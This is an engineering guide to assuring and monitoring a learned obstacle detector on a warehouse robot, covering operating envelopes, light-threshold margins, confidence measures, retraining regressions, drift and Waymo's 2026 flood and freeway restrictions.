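|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Surroundings and inputs | O and the effective region E | A light meter that stops the robot in dim light | Many conditions are hard to measure |
| Health | The component's internal state | E | A check on the detector's confidence | It depends on the component it is checking |
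| Behaviour | Outputs and actions | The safe region S | A speed limiter | Plausible errors get through |

An environment monitor is easiest to build when a single sensor is enough. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a photocell that detects when the light is too poor to fly a drone. Subtler changes, such as thin haze combined with glare, may take several measurements to detect, all of which must arrive in time to be useful.

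A behaviour monitor can check whether outputs are physically plausible. Suppose the detector reports a worker 2.5 metres away in one picture and nobody in the next, a tenth of a second later. The worker cannot have left the aisle in that time, so conventional software can treat the second report as an error. But if the detector never reports the worker, the software has no earlier report to compare. Adelard doubts that anyone can identify every possible wrong output, so a behaviour monitor may have to confine the whole system to actions known to be safe.

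Some monitors belong to two kinds. A geofence uses location tracking to keep a vehicle inside a permitted area, which limits the vehicle's behaviour and also keeps it in suitable surroundings. The drum-store operator could mark the dim aisles as closed on the robot's map. The closure would work even if the light meter broke, but it would not detect a failed lamp in an open aisle.

A monitor should not share the weaknesses of the component it checks. If software estimated the light level from the detector's own camera, automatic exposure could brighten the picture and mask the low light in the images that both the monitor and the detector use. A separate light meter avoids this, but a meter on top of the robot may read 300 lux while a worker stands in the shadow of a rack.

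Bloomfield and colleagues also exclude machine learning from the monitors in their 2021 template, because they need more confidence in the monitors than in the learned sensor. Five years later, Adelard accepts that some components may be so complex that only another AI system could monitor them. For the drum robot, excluding machine learning from the monitors still seems right, since conventional devices can measure speed, light and position.

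### Recovery paths

What a monitor should do depends on which region the system has left. Adelard describes the following possibilities.

- **Outside O, but inside S and E.** The system can keep working, as in the aisle where a new lamp gives 600 lux. The monitor only has to record the event, so that the owner can later check whether O was too small.
- **Outside E, but inside S.** The monitor has to intervene. If the light falls to 150 lux, the drum robot can slow to 0.25 m/s and rely on its bumper, provided there are no ladders in the aisle. Otherwise it has to stop.
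- **Outside S.** The monitor has to act even if the detector is working perfectly. Suppose someone leaves a trolley at a corner and cuts the robot's clear view from 3 metres to 1.5. The robot then has to slow from 1.5 to 1.0 m/s, the highest speed at which it can stop in time for a worker who steps out.

Bloomfield and colleagues list four recovery actions: correcting the course, continuing at reduced speed or capability, halting temporarily, and aborting the task. They assume that conventional software carries these out, so engineers can verify them with established methods.

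Stopping is a good safe state for the drum robot because the site keeps a second way out of every aisle. A drone in flight has no equivalent safe state. Nick Tudor, an engineer writing in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Safety Systems* (2025), argues that a safety monitor must supply a safe alternative when it blocks an action. Tudor co-founded a company whose tools are used to develop such monitors, but his argument also holds for the drum robot. For example, the monitor might block the control software's command to steer round a worker because the robot would hit a rack. The robot would then drive straight at the worker unless the monitor also applied the brakes.

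### Where to set the light threshold

Suppose the operator has excluded everything below 200 lux from O. If the monitor waits for a reading of 200 lux before it applies the brakes, the robot will come to rest somewhere darker. At 1.5 m/s, the robot travels 1.875 metres while stopping, which is the distance from the hazard analysis minus the half-metre gap to the worker. If the light can fall by 10 lux per metre along the aisle, it may drop by 18.75 lux over that distance. The robot must therefore begin to stop while the true level is at least 218.75 lux.

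The meter may also read up to 10% too high. The threshold for the reading is therefore

(200 + 10 × 1.875) × 1.1 ≈ 241 lux.

The margin can be smaller if the robot is slower or the meter is more accurate. At 1.0 m/s the robot stops within 1 metre, and the threshold falls to 231 lux. At full speed with a meter accurate to 2%, the threshold would be about 223 lux.

The margin makes part of the envelope unusable. The meter can also read 10% too low, so the robot may stop where the true level is as high as 267 lux, although the detector passed its tests there. If the robot needs to move drums at 220 lux, the supplier could extend E below 200 lux, so that the margin lies outside O. Otherwise the operator has to buy a better meter, run the robot more slowly or not use it for those drums.

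The calculation also depends on how steeply the light level falls. Near a failed lamp it might drop from 300 to 40 lux over 5 metres, or 52 lux per metre. A robot that began to stop at a reading of 241 lux could come to rest in about 121 lux. Allowing for this slope everywhere would raise the threshold to 327 lux and rule out much of the store. A better solution is for the lighting system to report failed lamps, so that the operator can close the area around them on the robot's map.

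No threshold helps if a lamp fails directly above the moving robot. With about 17 lamp failures a year, 40 lamps and 2,000 working hours, this should happen roughly once in ten years. For anyone to be hurt, a worker would also have to be in the robot's path during the two seconds it takes to stop, so the operator can probably justify accepting the risk.

### False alarms and repeated switching

Random variation in the readings can stop the robot in good light. Suppose the meter takes ten readings a second, which average 256 lux in one aisle with a standard deviation of 5 lux. A reading of 241 lux is then three standard deviations below the average. About one reading in 740 will be that low, so the robot will stop unnecessarily about every 75 seconds.

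The monitor could instead wait for three low readings in a row. This takes another 0.2 seconds, in which the robot travels 0.3 metres, so the threshold has to rise to 244 lux. Single readings fall below the new threshold more often, but if the errors are independent, three in a row cause a false stop only about once in 50 hours of driving in that aisle.

Another problem is repeated switching. Suppose the monitor slows the robot to 0.5 m/s when the light falls to 244 lux and stops it at 225 lux, which leaves enough margin at the lower speed. In an aisle with a lamp every 5 metres, readings might swing between 255 lux under the lamps and 235 lux in the gaps. The robot would then slow down and speed up again about six times in 30 metres.

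Engineers usually prevent this repeated switching by requiring a higher reading, say 260 lux, for speeding up again than for slowing down. The robot then stays slow for the whole aisle and takes a minute instead of 20 seconds. Better lamps would save that time, but lowering the threshold to 230 lux would only remove the safety margin.

False alarms can also be dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that overly sensitive monitors can lead to unsafe behaviour elsewhere in the system. If the robot keeps stopping in a narrow aisle, for example, workers may start climbing round it. They also consider that someone might trigger a monitor on purpose. In the drum store, a piece of tape over the light meter would stop work.

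### Confidence scores and unfamiliar inputs

Nothing on the robot measures whether a worker is kneeling or how closely a jacket resembles the drum behind it. A supplier may instead offer a confidence score or a test for out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike the component's training data.

The monitor flags an image when the detector's highest output score for it is low. This takes almost no extra computation, but a network can give a wrong answer a high score.

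A network turns each picture into a list of internal numbers. An internal-distance monitor measures how far this list is from those produced by the training pictures. The list for a flooded aisle might be far from all of them. The list for a worker in a white suit against a white wall could be close to those for empty aisles, because the network never registered the features that would distinguish the worker.

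**Learned confidence.** Bloomfield and colleagues describe networks that output both a prediction P and a confidence c between 0 and 1. The training procedure judges the blend

cP + (1 − c)T,

where T is the correct answer. If the network gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.3, a confidence of 0.9 produces a blend of 0.37, while a confidence of 0.2 produces 0.86. Low confidence therefore reduces the measured error on difficult pictures, and a separate penalty discourages the network from using it on every picture. The result can work well as an environment monitor, but a confidence of 0.9 does not mean that the network is right nine times out of ten. The supplier has to find a suitable threshold by testing, and has to find it again after every change to the model.

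**Stability.** Another method makes many small variations of a picture, mainly by changing the features that matter most to the output. If the network gives 60 of 100 variations the same answer as the original, the confidence is 0.6. This method requires no changes to the network, and it shows when small changes to the picture can change the answer. But Bloomfield and colleagues consider it unsuitable as an environment monitor, because the network can give the same wrong answer for an unfamiliar picture and all its variations.

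A supplier who promises "a confidence score" could mean one of many measures. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a study that identified more than 50 for a single task, estimating depth from pairs of images.

Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors to detect out-of-distribution errors. All the detection methods assume that the training data have the same distribution as the data in operation, and in some cases improving detection makes predictions less accurate. A monitor built from the training data or from the component's own outputs also has many of the same problems that make the component hard to trust. Adelard recommends making components more robust to unfamiliar inputs and using the hazard analysis to explore what happens when an error goes undetected. It also warns against using confidence values in reliability calculations.

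Another reason for caution is that most flags can be false when unfamiliar pictures are rare. Suppose a method flags 95% of unfamiliar pictures and only 5% of familiar ones, and that 1 picture in 1,000 is unfamiliar. In 1,000 pictures, it flags about 50 familiar ones and one unfamiliar one, so only about 2% of its flags are correct. At ten pictures a second, the robot would get a false flag about every two seconds. The supplier can reduce false flags by raising the threshold, but the method then misses more unfamiliar pictures.

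Confidence measures are still useful as an additional warning. The system can respond to a flag by slowing the robot or saving the picture for the supplier to examine. But the absence of a flag is not evidence that the robot is inside E, since only the tests in each cell can show that.

### Boundaries that a monitor can measure

Engineers can define the boundary in measurable terms from the start instead of adding a monitor to an existing one. *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, a University of Waterloo thesis, criticises existing work on automated driving for lacking a directly quantitative ODD and a general strategy for monitoring learning-based systems.

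*Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* (2022) presents a way to learn such boundaries without knowing how the component works. The monitor receives a sequence of measurable observations and predicts whether the system is about to leave its ODD. For the drum robot, engineers could simulate many runs, record the speed, light and position in each, and note which runs became unsafe. A program would fit a rule to these records and search for runs that the rule gets wrong. It would then add those runs to the records and fit a better rule.

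Defining the permitted region using only measurable quantities makes it smaller. Suppose the detector works at 220 lux for workers in light clothing but not for those in dark overalls. The monitor cannot measure clothing, so it has to treat 220 lux as outside the region for everyone. The operator could bring 220 lux back into the region by banning dark overalls.

The measurements can be wrong. The main example in *Runtime Monitoring under Uncertainty in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Torfah, 2025) is an aircraft on its landing approach, with vehicles on the ground. The monitor has to estimate the risk of a collision from imperfect perception. It weighs each possible course of events by its probability, by how likely it is to produce the observed readings, and by its risk.

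The same reasoning could reveal a stuck light meter. Suppose that 1% of meters are stuck, and that a working meter shows exactly the same value along 10 metres of aisle only 1% of the time. If the robot drives 10 metres and the reading stays at 300 lux, the two explanations have these weights:

- working meter: 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099,
- stuck meter: 0.01 × 1 = 0.01.

The meter is therefore about as likely to be stuck as working, although no single reading looked unusual. The computation needed to follow every possible course of events grows quickly as readings accumulate. Torfah describes work with Junges and Seshia that reduced this growth from exponential to polynomial for one widely used class of models.

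### Connecting the monitor to the hazard analysis

A monitor can also use what analysts already know about the causes of failure. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, studied a self-parking car that has to avoid pedestrians. They start from a hazard, such as failing to detect an object, and use a fault tree to trace the events that lead to it. They link each event to measurable conditions, such as fog, light and speed.

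The fault tree becomes a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that a program can update when new readings arrive. The network multiplies the probabilities of two causes when both must occur, and calculates the probability of at least one when either is enough.

For the drum robot, suppose that detection is at risk if the light is dim *and* the worker wears dark overalls, or if the floor is wet. If these conditions are independent, with probabilities of 10%, 20% and 2%, the probability that detection is at risk is

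1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.2) × (1 − 0.02) ≈ 4%.

When the meter shows dim light, the first probability rises from 10% to 100%, and the result rises to about 22%. The monitor can therefore take clothing into account without measuring it.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also include how well the data cover the relevant scenarios, how adequate the tests were, and how uncertain the model is about its current output. They estimate this uncertainty by running the network several times with random parts switched off and comparing the outputs. The resulting confidence value changes with the surroundings. They demonstrated it in the CARLA driving simulator, with a script that changed the weather while the car was driving.

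The demonstration shows that the calculation can run inside a vehicle's control loop, but the researchers did not measure whether low confidence predicts missed pedestrians. Experts supply the initial probabilities, and the calculation cannot account for a cause missing from the fault tree. For example, the drum-store team's first fault tree would not have included a wet floor.

The researchers also use simulated runs to refine the ODD's limits automatically, and their published example shows why an engineer should review the result. In the same light and fog, the rules place a car inside the ODD at 40 km/h and outside it at 50 km/h. At 60 km/h in dry weather, two rules conflict, with one placing the car inside the ODD and the other placing it outside.

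### Forecasting a violation

A threshold on the current state may give too little warning, so in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, Sharifi and Stocco (2024) trained models to forecast violations of a safety requirement. They explain that companies that assemble autonomous systems often buy the learned components from others, so their method uses a component's past outputs and the operating context, and does not need its internal values.

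It also forecasts violations by the whole system rather than errors by the component. If a car mistakes an animal for a pedestrian and stops, the detector has made an error, but the car may still be safe.

The method needs a number that is negative while the system is safe and reaches zero when the system violates the requirement. For the drum robot, this could be its stopping distance minus its distance from the worker. At full speed with a worker 3 metres away, the number is 2.375 − 3 = −0.625 metres. The model forecasts a range of future values, and using the upper end of that range makes the monitor more cautious. If the middle forecast is −0.3 metres but there is a 0.5% chance of a value above 0.1 metres, a monitor set to the 99.5% level raises an alarm.

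Sharifi tested four models on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a centre line and on a simulated self-driving car. When forecasting three seconds ahead at the 99.5% level, the best model predicted nearly all violations of the aircraft's limit on distance from the line, and more than 92% of its alarms were correct. For the car, it predicted 98.5% of violations. Forecasts 12 seconds ahead were less accurate overall.

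These are good results, but violations were common in the test data, occurring in about a third of the car's test episodes. The aircraft broke its heading limit less often than its distance limit, and a smaller share of the heading alarms were correct. In a drum store where violations are very rare, most alarms could be false even with the same model. The forecast also depends on what the detector reports, so it would not account for a worker the detector never reports.

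### Handing over to a person

Sharifi chose a forecast of three seconds because a person needs at least that long to take control of a vehicle travelling at 30 miles per hour. A car at that speed covers about 40 metres in three seconds. In the same time, the drum robot at full speed covers 4.5 metres, but it has a clear view of only 3 metres. Even a supervisor who took control in three seconds could not stop the robot before it reached a worker who came into view at 3 metres.

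The supervisor would also need a larger margin for the light level. The robot would travel 6.375 metres during a three-second reaction time and the stop that follows, so the alarm would have to sound at 290 lux instead of 241. A supervisor who first has to look up from other work will need even longer. The robot should therefore stop automatically and hand over to the supervisor only once it has stopped.

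Adelard expects most handovers to go to a person, because a conventional system is unlikely to be able to do the learned component's job. The person needs to know the state of the system, what has changed recently and the conditions in which it was working. For the drum robot, a useful message would give the aisle, the light reading, whether the robot is carrying a drum and whether the supplier has updated the detector since the last shift. An operator who does not know about the update may blame the lamps for new false stops.

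A person also has to notice problems that trigger no alarm. Adelard distinguishes problem detection, the suspicion that something may be wrong, from error detection, the realisation that something *is* wrong. People then have to find the cause, limit the harm and correct the fault. Suspicion depends heavily on experience, and a wrong but plausible output, such as a false report that an aisle is empty, gives people little reason to suspect a problem.

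A worker who sees the robot approaching without slowing down has much better evidence than the supervisor has. The site could therefore put stop buttons in the aisles and make it easy to report near misses. Adelard wants operators to challenge the system when they have doubts, even if an investigation then finds no fault. Current AI cannot meaningfully explain why it produced an output, so the investigators will need logs. The drum robot's logs should include the pictures, sensor readings and detector reports from before the stop.

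The connection to the supervisor can also fail. In the Safety-Critical Systems Club article, Tudor argues that an aircraft must be able to make its own safety decisions because communications will fail at some point, and a ground controller can then do very little. The drum robot must also stop by itself if it loses its radio link.

With one false stop every 50 hours, the drum-store operator would have up to 40 a year, often enough for people to get into the habit of pressing "restart" without looking. The site could require the operator to compare the robot's light reading with a second meter and check the aisle on a separate camera before the robot moves again.

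## Revising the regions after retraining, drift or wider use

The monitors check whether the system stays within boundaries that the team set for one version of the detector, one store and one set of brakes. When any of these changes, someone has to work out which boundaries have changed before anyone can rely on the monitors again.

| Change | What moves | What to repeat | What may carry over | Who approves |
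|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector | The effective region E, possibly anywhere | Tests in every cell | The test plan and the analysis of the brakes | Supplier |
| Drift in the surroundings or sensors | The real conditions, away from the written envelope O | Tests with the new mix of conditions | Results from unaffected cells | Site operator |
| New site or task | O grows | Hazard analysis and tests for the new part | Results for the same detector in similar conditions | Site operator |
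| Changed plant or new hazard | The safe region S | Hazard analysis | Test records, scored again | Safety analyst |

The parties who draw each region are the approvers. After retraining, drift or wider use, the reviewer also has to repeat the containment check, because changing one region can affect the others.

Suppose the site starts to store heavier drums than the analyst assumed, and the loaded robot now brakes at 0.8 m/s² instead of 1. The speed limit falls from 1.79 to 1.64 m/s, which is still above the robot's top speed, so O stays inside S. But at 1.5 m/s the robot now needs 2.66 metres instead of 2.375, and the supplier's tests accepted any report made before the gap closed to 2.375 metres. The supplier can rescore the old runs if it logged the distance of each first report, but has to repeat them if it logged only "detected" or "missed".

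### What retraining does to a working model

After updating conventional software, engineers trace which parts of the program the change can affect and repeat only the tests of those parts. They cannot do this for a learned component, because retraining can change its behaviour anywhere. Adelard's study for ONR adds that developers may also have to repeat the hazard analysis if the new tests reveal new kinds of error.

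A *negative flip* is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Average accuracy does not show how many there are. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) gives an example of two updates that change accuracy by the same amount, although one causes negative flips in 1 case in 10 and the other in 3 in 10.

In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on half of the 1,000 classes in a standard collection of photographs, then replaced it with a larger network trained on all of them. The error rate on the original classes fell from 25.55% to 22.32%, but 6.14% of the images went from right to wrong (called "negative flips"), so about 9.4% went from wrong to right. A training method designed to protect the old classes reduced the negative flips to 3.49%.

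An experiment in *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) is closer to the drum robot's case. The researchers trained an object detector on simulated daytime street scenes, then trained it further on only night scenes. They scored the detector by mean average precision.

| Training | Score by day | Score by night |
|---|---|---|
| Separate day and night detectors | 36.23 | 33.77 |
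| Day first, then night | 28.76 | 35.29 |
| Day and night together | 36.41 | 34.24 |

Training on bright and dim pictures together avoided the loss, so a supplier that wants better results in dim light should keep the bright pictures in the training data. This makes worse results in other conditions less likely but does not rule them out.

The usual tests miss some kinds of damage. Bui, Moon and colleagues (*Losing the name before the box*, 2026) adapted four types of detector to narrow jobs and counted how many objects outside the job's list of classes each detector still put a box around. Accuracy on the listed classes rose, but the share of other objects that were boxed fell by 5 to 63 percentage points under a strict criterion for how well a box must fit. The test sets for the jobs contained no such objects, so their scores could not show the loss. Likewise, a drum-store supplier that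 tests only with dummies could pass every cell with a detector that has become worse at finding ladders.

An update can also disrupt the software that uses the component's results. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) deals with driving systems in which later modules use the perception model's internal features. If developers update that model, they may have to retrain or adapt those modules too.

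### Testing the retrained drum robot

Suppose the supplier retrains its detector because many customers have dim aisles. The new version passes 546 clean runs in each of the three cells that the review had left open, including the one for failed lamps. All twelve cells now have a pass, but the passes in the nine bright cells came from the old version. The supplier has to test the new version in those nine cells too, which takes 4,914 runs and 164 hours on top of the 55 hours already spent.

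A smaller regression test, which checks whether an update has broken something that used to work, might consist of 30 runs in each of the nine bright cells, or 270 runs over nine hours. If the new detector misses 20% of workers in one cell, 30 runs will almost certainly reveal it. If it misses 5%, there is about a 21% chance that all 30 runs will be clean. A clean result shows only that the miss rate in that cell is below about 10%, which is ten times the limit. Pooling the 270 runs lowers the bound to 1.1%, but only for the average over the nine cells. The small test is a good way to reject a bad version within a day or two, before the supplier starts the week-long full test.

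Careful test selection does not remove the problem. In *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) studied simulated robot arms controlled by a sequence of learned modules. Versions of a module differed only in the random starting values used in training, yet swapping one version for another changed the success rate of a two-armed task by between −59 and +55 percentage points. A standard tool that selects tests by looking for changed files selected no tests when it checked the code, which had not changed, and all of them when it checked the model files, which always change.

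Qin and colleagues tested each new module on its own and repeated the whole-task test only when the first result was close. This halved the testing effort and caught 15 of the 24 updates that failed to improve the success rate. Testing the whole task every time caught only 12, because the acceptance rule tolerated drops of up to 5 points. A supplier that allows a similar tolerance should assume that an update can cause a drop within it and still pass.

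The supplier could also play recordings of the old runs to the new detector. These are a fair sample if the supplier has not used them to train the new version or to choose between candidates. But in each recording, the robot brakes when the old detector reports the dummy. If the new detector reports it later, the real robot would have been closer to the dummy than the recording shows, so the testers have to stage that run again. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a similar difficulty with safety monitors, where a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. The recordings also cannot reveal a weakness that both versions share, because the old detector missed nobody in them.

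Another option is to keep the old detector for bright light and use the new one only in dim light. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lists this approach, choosing between old and new predictions case by case, as a known way to limit negative flips. In the day-and-night experiment, a program that sent each picture to the right detector almost matched the detectors' separate scores.

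The drum robot could switch detectors at a light reading of 250 lux. With a meter error of 10%, either detector may have to work anywhere from 227 to 278 lux, so the new one also needs to pass the three cells from 200 to 300 lux. Testing it in all six cells takes 109 hours, half the time of a full retest. The old evidence for the bright cells stays valid, but the map depends on 15 passes instead of 12, so the risk of it containing a bad cell rises from 5% to 6.25%.

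This works because the choice can be based on a light meter reading. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for signals, such as the model's confidence, that would predict which answers an update to a small language model had broken. No signal was best for all tasks and updates. In three cases they describe, they sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model, and only one case showed a clear net gain.

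### How much old evidence is worth

When the operator wants to use the same robot in a second store, the detector stays the same but O grows. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much of the first store's record to count as evidence for the second, between none and all of it. Ignoring the record would waste evidence, while counting it in full would assume that the second store is no harder.

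In one example, a car has driven in a city in winter, and an assessor wants to know how safe it is in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse and, before seeing any driving, 80% confident that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 scenarios in each season. The method uses the least favourable starting assumptions that fit these beliefs. After 200 summer scenarios without failure, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the summer failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds little because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is no worse.

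The calculation assumes that the car itself does not change. An earlier study, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), also covers a new software version. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, enough to support a certain safety claim with 95% confidence. How far version B must drive to support the same claim depends on how sure the assessor is that B is no worse than A:

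| Confidence that B is no worse | Fatality-free miles B still needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

With 80% confidence, B needs more miles than A did. A's assessment also relied on prior confidence in its design, whereas B has only the comparison with A.

The argument that the component will perform no worse after a change matters more than the amount of old evidence. When the change is a move to a second store, the operator can support that argument by measuring the lamps, sight lines and floor. The argument is much weaker for a retrained detector, because retraining can cause negative flips (errors on inputs the old version handled correctly) even when average performance improves. A long run of successful updates doesn't prove that the latest one is no worse, because it may break the trend.

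Evidence from simulation needs the same scrutiny. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) points out that after retraining or a sensor change, earlier agreement between simulator and reality may still support some claims but not others. If the drum robot gets a new camera, the simulated stopping distances remain valid, but the simulated misses need to be checked against real runs again.

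### Drift

Drift can make old results misleading even when the robot itself has not changed. Adelard notes that a learned component tends to do better in conditions that were common in its training data, so a description of its surroundings has to include how often each condition occurs. Training on a wider range of conditions can make the component less sensitive to drift but also somewhat less accurate.

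A detector that misses one in ten kneeling workers and no one else has a miss rate of 0.5% when 5% of workers kneel, which meets the 1% limit. If a new inspection job raises the share who kneel to 30%, the miss rate rises to 3%, even though speed and light are the same. The site operator can detect this change by comparing what people do in the store with the mix of postures in the tests. About 27 of the 546 runs in a cell would have had a kneeling dummy, which is too few to set a useful limit for kneeling workers, so the supplier needs new runs.

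Sensors also drift. If grime on the lens blocks 40% of the light, the camera's pictures at 300 lux look roughly like pictures taken at 180 lux, while the separate light meter still reads 300. A daily run with a dummy would reveal the problem slowly, because a detector that now misses 5% of workers would take about 20 days on average to miss the dummy. Comparing the brightness of the pictures with the meter reading would reveal the grime much sooner, and cleaning the lens would restore the old conditions.

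People's habits can also move away from the rules behind S and E. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) discusses an aircraft that has to switch off its learned perception when it strays too far from its path on the ground. If operators relax the permitted distance, the safety record should still count violations of the original limit. Otherwise, relaxing the rule would make the system look safer than it is. Similarly, a drum-store operator who starts letting the robot out onto a slightly damp floor should still count every trip on a floor that is not dry as a violation.

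### Widening the envelope in stages

An operator can plan a larger envelope as a series of steps, as when Waymo took its driverless cars from city streets onto freeways. For the drum robot with its retrained detector, the steps might be:

1. Work in the bright part of the store after the nine bright cells pass.
2. Enter the dim aisles at 0.25 m/s, relying on the bumper and with ladders banned.
3. Drive at 1.0 m/s there if the two dim cells have passed and the slow trips revealed no new kind of failure.
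4. Keep working under failed lamps at up to 0.5 m/s if that cell has passed too.

The operator should set the conditions for each step in advance, including what would send the robot back a step. The analyst has to confirm that each new part lies in S, and the reviewer repeats this check before the robot enters that part.

Salako and Muhammad summarise a method by Bishop and colleagues, "confidence bootstrapping", that links such stages to predictions over a limited period. A simple calculation shows why the period matters. If all miss rates are equally likely at the start, then after n clean encounters, the probability that the next m will also be clean is

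(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After 200 clean encounters, the estimated probability that the next 20 will all be clean is 91%, but for the next 200 it is only 50%. A good first year therefore supports a short extension far better than a long one. Bishop and colleagues use more cautious starting assumptions.

Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, argue that the expected level of safety has to be acceptable before deployment, but that the remaining uncertainty may be tolerable if feedback from operation quickly reduces it. That feedback depends on people noticing and reporting failures. In the drum store, a worker who steps aside in time may never report that the robot failed to slow down.

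### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices with AI include future changes in their application for the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends a plan with three parts: the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact.

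The FDA reviews the predetermined change control plan as part of the original application. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024), which covers an earlier version of the guidance, says this approach may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve. Some modifications still require a new application, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance is not legally binding.

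A similar plan for the drum robot could allow the supplier to add pictures of workers in dim light, but not to change the camera or the type of network. It would require 546 clean runs in all twelve cells and a separate test with ladders and trolleys, and it would name the person who can restore the old version. The impact assessment would cover what happens if bright-light performance gets worse. A version that failed in one cell would stay out of the store, even if the plan had been approved. The plan's main weakness is that the people who write it have to foresee the harmful side effects of retraining, which Adelard considers unpredictable. That is a reason to include broad tests even for a narrow change.

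### Components that keep learning in service

Some components keep adjusting themselves after installation. The best argument for this is that a fixed component also becomes less reliable when its surroundings drift. Collecting pictures, retraining and retesting can take weeks, while the robot relies on a detector suited to how the store used to be. A component that learns on site could adapt within hours, including to conditions that nobody thought to test.

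If the detector kept learning while in use, the earlier tests would no longer apply to it. If it changed every night, each version would need about nine days of round-the-clock testing. It might also learn the wrong thing, because the robot usually gets no sign that it has missed a worker.

Even mild adaptation can make a detector cover fewer objects outside its listed classes. Many detectors store averages of their internal values, and developers often recalculate these from pictures taken at a new site. Bui and colleagues compared this with moving the averages back towards their original values. Accuracy on the listed classes was about the same, but detectors with recalculated averages covered 2.2 to 4.8 percentage points fewer of the unlisted objects.

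Adelard would limit continuous learning to applications that can tolerate any future behaviour of the component. This seems right for the drum robot. Its operator can get most of the benefit of continuous learning by saving pictures from the store and having the supplier retrain the detector offline, then installing the new version only after it passes the tests. The detector adapts more slowly this way, but the robot can slow down or stop in the meantime. A different component could keep learning the order in which to move the drums, provided every possible order is safe.

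## Waymo's freeway and flood restrictions in 2026

In 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, repeatedly narrowed the conditions in which its cars may drive, after some had driven into flood water and others into closed freeway lanes. Waymo first kept its cars away from certain places at certain times, then suspended service in whole cities, and by November had withdrawn its cars from all US freeways. Much of the record comes from recall reports it filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that Waymo describes such a recall as notice that it intends to fix the software. The cars do not go back to a workshop in these recalls.

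### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, floodwater swept away an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car had detected that the water might be impassable and had slowed down, but drove on.

On the same day, Waymo narrowed what it calls the approved scope of operation for all 3,791 affected cars, excluding further conditions in which a car was likely to meet a flooded, high-speed road. Waymo enforced these limits through weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. The limits were an interim remedy. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) still listed the final remedy as under development on 11 May.

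The interim limits were not enough, and about a month after the San Antonio incident, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas. SFist (2026) attributed the suspensions to extreme weather and to cars driving into flooded areas.

The car in San Antonio detected the water but kept going, so better detection alone would not have saved it. A test that counted only undetected floods would have recorded this encounter as a success. The effective region for floods therefore has to describe what the whole car does, including whether it stops. The recall report does not explain why the car kept going. One difficulty may be that sensors detect the surface of the water but not its depth, and a car that stops for every large puddle on a fast road creates a different hazard.

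### Construction zones in spring

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. In April and May 2026, 13 of its cars drove into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two different patterns:

- In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a ramp and entered construction zones planned in advance.
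- In the Bay Area, seven cars on 18 May drove between the cones that closed off the adjacent lane and entered lanes with active construction.

Waymo said the software in the cars that entered freeway construction zones in the Bay Area may have failed to recognise the zones, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, CBS News reported a passenger's account of a ride in May when the car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights.

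After the Phoenix entries, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. It restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and then recalled 3,871 cars. On 16 June, it began installing software meant to recognise construction zones better, prioritise them over other hazards and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to assist a car that had entered one.

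The slowing rule is meant to return the car to the safe region after it has left the effective region. The rule helps if the car recognises the zone late, but not if the car never recognises it.

Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, nine days after the first updates. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) did not report the return until 29 July. Waymo may have started with a limited service, but the recall report does not specify who was riding in June.

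### Closed lanes in autumn and the California ban

Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes after the update. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, in its account of the recall, *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, reports that cones, patrol cars or works vehicles closed these lanes.

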